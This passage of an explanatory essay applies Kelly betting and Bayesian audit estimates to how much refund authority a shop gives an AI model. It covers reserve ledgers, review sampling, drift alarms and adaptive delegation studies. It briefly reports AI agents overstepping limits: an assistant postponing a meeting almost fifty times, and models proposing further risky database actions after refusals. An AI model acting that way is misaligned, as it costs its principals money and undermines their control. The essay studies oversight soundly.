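The shop's estimate carries about as much information as 50 cases would. When 50 tasks run at once, the shared error in the estimate adds as much variance to the total as chance variation in the individual results, so the shop should stake about half as much on each task as it would on one task alone. With 450 tasks, it should stake about a tenth as much.

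To check the formula, the table shows the stake that maximises expected log growth, calculated numerically. The calculation uses the shop's odds and a posterior mean of 75.25%, which give a single-task Kelly stake of 0.01.

| Tasks at once | Stake per task, formula | Stake per task, numerical | Total share of budget exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 25% |
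| 450 | 0.00102 | 0.00101 | 46% |

Nine times as many tasks justify less than twice the total exposure. By the formula, total exposure in this example never exceeds about 51% of the budget, however many tasks the shop adds. Adding tasks averages out luck on individual tasks but not the error they share, and only checking more cases can reduce that error.

Running tasks together would matter much less if they didn't share an estimate. *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* (2026) finds that for independent bets with small edges, the best stakes for simultaneous bets differ from those for single bets only by an amount that scales with the cube of the edge. For example, a gambler with two even-money bets that each win 55% of the time should stake 9.9% of their money on each, compared with 10% on one alone. *Utility-Invariant Support Selection and Eventwise Decoupling for Simultaneous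 Independent Multi-Outcome Bets* (2026) adds that other independent bets don't change which outcomes are worth betting on. Neither result applies to tasks that share an uncertain success rate.

### When the budget becomes the limit

The small-stakes formula fails for the requests the shop most wants to automate. At 83%, the single-task stake is 0.32 of the budget. Staking half of that on each of 50 tasks would take eight times the budget.

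Tepelyan and Lam (2026) point out in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that simultaneous stakes must add up to less than the whole budget, since every bet could lose. There is generally no formula for the best stakes, and computing them by listing every combination of wins and losses works only up to about 24 bets. Their method handles hundreds but assumes the bets are independent.

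Scaling the formula's answer down to fit the budget can give the wrong mix. Hsieh and Barmish tried this with Tesla and IBM share prices from early 2013. The formula's answer was to put 5.3 times the account's value into Tesla and 2.7 times into IBM. Scaling those amounts to fit the account gave 66% and 34%, but the best choice for those prices was to put everything into Tesla.

Solving the problem exactly doesn't make the shop cautious either. With many unrelated requests at an estimated 83%, maximising log growth exposes almost the entire budget, even after allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the 400-unit budget covers 133 requests at 3 units each, and if the true success rate were only 70%, those requests would leave the shop about 27 units worse off than reviewing them.

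The claims for faulty kettles are different because they all depend on the same reading of the warranty. The decisions on a hundred such claims would all be right or all be wrong, so the limit of 42 between checks still applies. A new kind of forged receipt could link requests in the same way, and the shop might not notice until it had lost the money.

The shop should therefore put a hard cap on the total exposed at any time, based on what it could afford to lose if everything went wrong at once. A cap of half the budget would allow 66 ordinary requests. The Kelly rule doesn't supply such a cap. In another of Hsieh and Barmish's examples, a gambler makes 252 even-money bets, each with a 99% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 98% of the gambler's money on each bet, and there is a 92% chance of losing that much at least once.

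### Counting what is outstanding

Tasks count as simultaneous if the shop commits to them before it learns how the earlier ones turned out and adjusts its stakes. If the shop discovers wrong refunds only in a monthly audit, a month of refunds is one batch, even if the model decides them one by one.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a program that tracks this exposure. Before an AI agent takes a risky action, the program sets aside a reserve for the possible loss. All the agents draw on one ledger, so two of them can't spend the same part of the budget. If the remaining budget is too small for an action's reserve, the program substitutes a safer action, such as drafting something for a person to approve. It also treats a refund split into five smaller ones as a single exposure. A similar rule might have stopped the software assistant that postponed one meeting almost fifty times.

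Chen tried the program on five simulated customer-service cases, including a routine return and a refund flagged as possible fraud. The losses include those from wrongly turning customers away.

| Control | Share of authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
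| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the agent had slightly more authority than under the fixed cap and lost about half as much. The five cases are invented, so they can't establish how large the benefit would be in a real shop, but they show why a limit on each action is a poor substitute for a limit on the total.

Chen also proves that total losses will stay within the reserves with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that each reserve is large enough with its own required probability, given everything that has happened so far. If the shop calculates every reserve from the same overestimated success rate, all of them could be too small. How well a ledger limits exposure depends on how accurately the shop estimates losses, so the ledger still needs regular audits.

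### Tasks done one after another

If the shop learns the result of each task and adjusts its budget before the next one, it can maximise log growth by staking the Kelly fraction calculated from the current posterior mean, as it would for a single task. It doesn't need the *n*/(*n* + *N*) discount.

Browne and Whitt also show how to calculate how much growth a gambler loses by having to learn the odds while betting. A separate, rough calculation for the shop suggests that if every decision could take the full Kelly stake, knowing the true success rate exactly would raise average log growth from 0.019 to about 0.028 per decision. The growth lost to uncertainty is roughly 1/(2*n), so four times as many checked cases would reduce it to a quarter.

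A gambler sees the result of every bet, so he learns no more from a large stake than from a small one. The shop learns only from the decisions it checks, but how much it learns from them doesn't depend on the stake either. The shop therefore has no reason to give the model more authority just to learn about it. If the model loses its authority, the shop can keep learning by asking the model for decisions and comparing them with the staff's.

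The more cautious shop, whose satisfaction with a budget *w* follows −1/*w*, still has to allow for uncertainty about the success rate over a long run. Suppose it stakes 0.17 on each of 100 decisions. The average of 1/*w* for its final budget, which this shop wants to keep low, is about 28 times as high if the true success rate is 70% as it is at 83%. After a single decision, the difference is about 3%. Over many decisions, even a small chance that the model is bad can therefore outweigh the more likely outcomes.

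Learning about the model during the work reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Each mistake loses the shop money and lowers the shop's estimate of the model, so its prospects worsen just when it has less money. A shop that maximises log growth can ignore the fact that these effects occur together, because it adds them separately. A more risk-averse shop should stake less while its estimate is still rough.

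### Auditing what the model decides alone

Once the gate is in use, the shop still needs to check some of the requests that the model doesn't escalate. Ordinary code can send a random sample of them to staff too.

It is cheaper to check the sample before the refunds go out than afterwards. At a success rate of 83%, a check before payment costs 1 unit but prevents an average loss of 0.68 units, so the net cost of the information is 0.32 units per case. A check after payment costs the full unit unless the shop can recover the money.

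Staff need to record both the model's original decision and the corrected result, because corrections can hide the model's own error rate. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this "masking". If the shop's model is right 83% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its mistakes, about 95% of the finished decisions will be right. A manager who took that as the model's success rate would raise the Kelly stake from 0.32 to 0.80, the same mistake as trusting the model's stated confidence.

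Azevedo also calculates how much review a quality target requires:

share reviewed = (target − model's success rate) / (model's error rate × share of errors caught).

If a model is right 83% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes in the decisions they review, they must review about 46% of decisions, chosen at random, for 90% of all decisions to be right. They can review fewer if the model's confidence helps to pick out its mistakes.

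Azevedo's rule for dividing work among kinds of task is harder to accept, because it gives the model the largest share of the tasks it gets right about 75% of the time and a smaller share of those it almost always gets right. This follows from an assumed penalty that rises with the square of the amount delegated, weighted by a statistical measure of information. A shop that wants to save staff time should instead delegate most where the model is most reliable.

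### Updating the estimate after 20 audits

Before the audits, the shop's estimate is Beta(41.5, 8.5), with a mean of 83%. It then audits 20 random requests on which the model stated 95% confidence and would have acted alone. If the model decided 18 correctly, the new estimate is

Beta(41.5 + 18, 8.5 + 2) = Beta(59.5, 10.5),

with a mean of 59.5/70, or 85%. The Kelly stake rises from 0.32 to 0.40, and the limit on kettle claims rises from 42 to 53. The next table gives the results for other audit scores.

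| Right out of 20 | New estimate | Kelly fraction | Claims settled before a check | Chance the true rate is below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 0.51 | 68 | 0.3% |
| 18 | 85% | 0.40 | 53 | 2% |
| 16 | 82% | 0.29 | 38 | 7% |
| 14 | 79% | 0.17 | 22 | 18% |
| 12 | 76% | 0.06 | 7 | 37% |

Each additional mistake lowers the estimate by 1.4 percentage points and the limit by seven or eight claims. The gate for ordinary requests stays open in every row because every estimate is above 75%.

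If the shop believes the model's success rate is constant, it can raise or lower the stake after every batch of audits. The posterior mean already gives a small batch little weight, so the shop doesn't need to wait longer to raise the stake than to cut it. A shop that relies on a statistical guarantee should instead decide in advance when to test, and divide the permitted risk of error among the tests, as Shen does among thresholds.

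A constant success rate is a strong assumption, however, because new kinds of fraud or a change in the returns policy could make the old cases misleading. The shop should check whether each new batch fits the old estimate before combining it with the old cases. If the old estimate is sound, 12 or fewer right decisions out of 20 will occur only about 3% of the time, so 12 is a reasonable alarm level.

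When the alarm goes off, combining all the data would be too generous, because the resulting estimate of 76% leaves the gate open. The shop could instead cut the old record's weight to ten cases, which gives an estimate of 20.3/30, or 68%. It should then review everything until further checks show whether the model has become worse. If this is a false alarm, the shop loses only about 0.32 units on each unnecessary review.

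The alarm reliably detects only large declines. A batch of 20 would set it off 58% of the time if the model's success rate fell to 60%, but only 23% of the time if the rate fell to 70%. A slow decline could go undetected through several batches, so the shop should also gradually give old cases less weight. If it multiplies its old counts by 0.8 each month and adds 20 new audits, the estimate will eventually carry the weight of 100 cases. A smaller multiplier would detect a decline sooner but make the estimate less precise, so the shop would have to risk less on simultaneous tasks.

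Azevedo's model also lets old evidence fade, but it pulls the estimate back towards a fixed starting value. In one example, an AI is right 80% of the time, evidence arrives five times as fast as it fades, and the starting value is 50%. The estimate settles at 75%. Shrinking the old counts of right and wrong decisions by the same proportion avoids this permanent error.

### Separate estimates for different kinds of work

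A single success rate for all requests where the model states 95% confidence can hide a type of request that it handles badly. Gans argues that better models won't necessarily remove this unevenness. Doubling the supports of the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. In Gans's theory, even a user who learns efficiently is slow to find out where a model is reliable when tasks differ in many ways.

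The shop can estimate each type separately, but with 60 checked cases and a dozen types it would have about five cases for each. As a compromise, it can use the overall rate of 83% as a prior worth ten cases. Suppose staff check 12 claims for damaged goods and 12 for late delivery. If the model gets six of the damage claims right, the estimate for that type is (8.3 + 6)/22, or 65%, and those claims should go to staff. If it gets 11 of the late-delivery claims right, the estimate is 88% and the model can keep deciding them. Ten cases is a sensible weight if the shop expects success rates to vary by about 11 points between types.

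Separate estimates for each type of task don't automatically justify larger stakes on simultaneous tasks. If the shop divides 50 tasks and 50 checked cases equally among five types, each type has ten tasks and ten checked cases, so *n*/(*n* + *N*) is still one half. The benefit of separate estimates comes from moving authority away from the types the model handles badly.

### When the supplier changes the model

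When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the old version's record is only weak evidence of how reliable the new version's stated confidence is, even if the new version is better overall.

Suppose the shop has reached Beta(59.5, 10.5) with the old version and, when the version changes, cuts the record's weight to ten cases, giving Beta(8.5, 1.5). The mean is still 85%, but the chance that the true rate is below break-even rises from about 2% to 17%. The Kelly stake for a single task remains 0.40 because it depends only on the mean, but with 50 tasks at once the small-stakes factor falls from 0.59 to 0.18. The change of version therefore matters most to a shop that runs many tasks between checks or is more averse to losses.

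If the shop doesn't know whether the new version succeeds more often when its confidence is high, it may also make sense to start from a lower mean, the old version's overall success rate. If that rate is 80%, the single-task stake would halve to 0.20.

The shop can test the new version on old requests with almost no extra work, because staff already know the right decisions for them. The test should include requests from every level of confidence the old version stated, because the new version may state 95% confidence on different ones. The results would be misleading if the supplier had trained the new version on the shop's records. The shop should also check some current requests, since the old ones may no longer be typical.

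Chen's results are a reason not to assume that a newer model is safer. Three models proposed changes to a database, and Chen calculated that if nothing restrained them, losses would average $988 for GPT-4.1-mini, $1,013 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and $1,226 for GPT-5.4-mini. The models also differed in how often they proposed further risky actions after a refusal. A budget that suited one model could therefore run out sooner with another.

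### Rules that adjust authority automatically

Adding audit results to a Beta distribution is about the simplest way to revise a model's authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, a simulation study by Matthew Dixon, tests a more elaborate method on investment decisions. The AI's recommendation is averaged with that of a validated process, and the AI's authority is its weight in that average. A program lowers this weight when its estimate of market conditions is uncertain, has just changed sharply or points to heavy losses.

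In one test, Dixon changed only the AI's reported confidence, and the weight stayed at exactly 0.761 because reported confidence doesn't affect the quantities the program uses to choose it. This design protects a principal from unfounded claims of confidence, but it would also discard useful information from a model like B, whose confidence separates safe requests from doubtful ones.

Dixon simulated four kinds of AI, with 500 runs for each. The table gives average annual growth.

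| AI | Validated process alone | AI alone | Adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Suddenly failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Reliable | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the failing AI, the mixture cut the average worst fall from 35% to 12.5%. With the reliable AI, it achieved only about a third of the possible extra growth.

Dixon also compared the adaptive method with five simpler rules, using 100 runs for each kind of AI and a score that balances the AI's usefulness against the risks of relying on it. When the AI was persistently poor, the best rule was Bayesian shrinkage, which moves quickly towards the validated process. It scored −0.0016, against −0.0022 for the adaptive method, a difference that could be due to chance. The adaptive method scored highest for the other three kinds of AI, by wider margins. When the AI was improving,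 it scored 0.0557, against 0.0077 for the next-best rule.

These wins are weaker evidence than they look, because Dixon built the adaptive method to do well on this kind of score. On risk-adjusted investment return, the adaptive method ranked the same on average as a plain confidence threshold. In a replay of real market data, the method raised the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76 as Dixon improved the AI's evidence, but the risk-adjusted return fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

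All of this comes from one author's simulations and a replay of stored AI outputs, with no test of a working system. The results somewhat support automatic adjustment when a model's quality changes quickly. They give the shop little reason to replace regular audits and a simple running count for a refund model that changes only when the supplier releases a new version.
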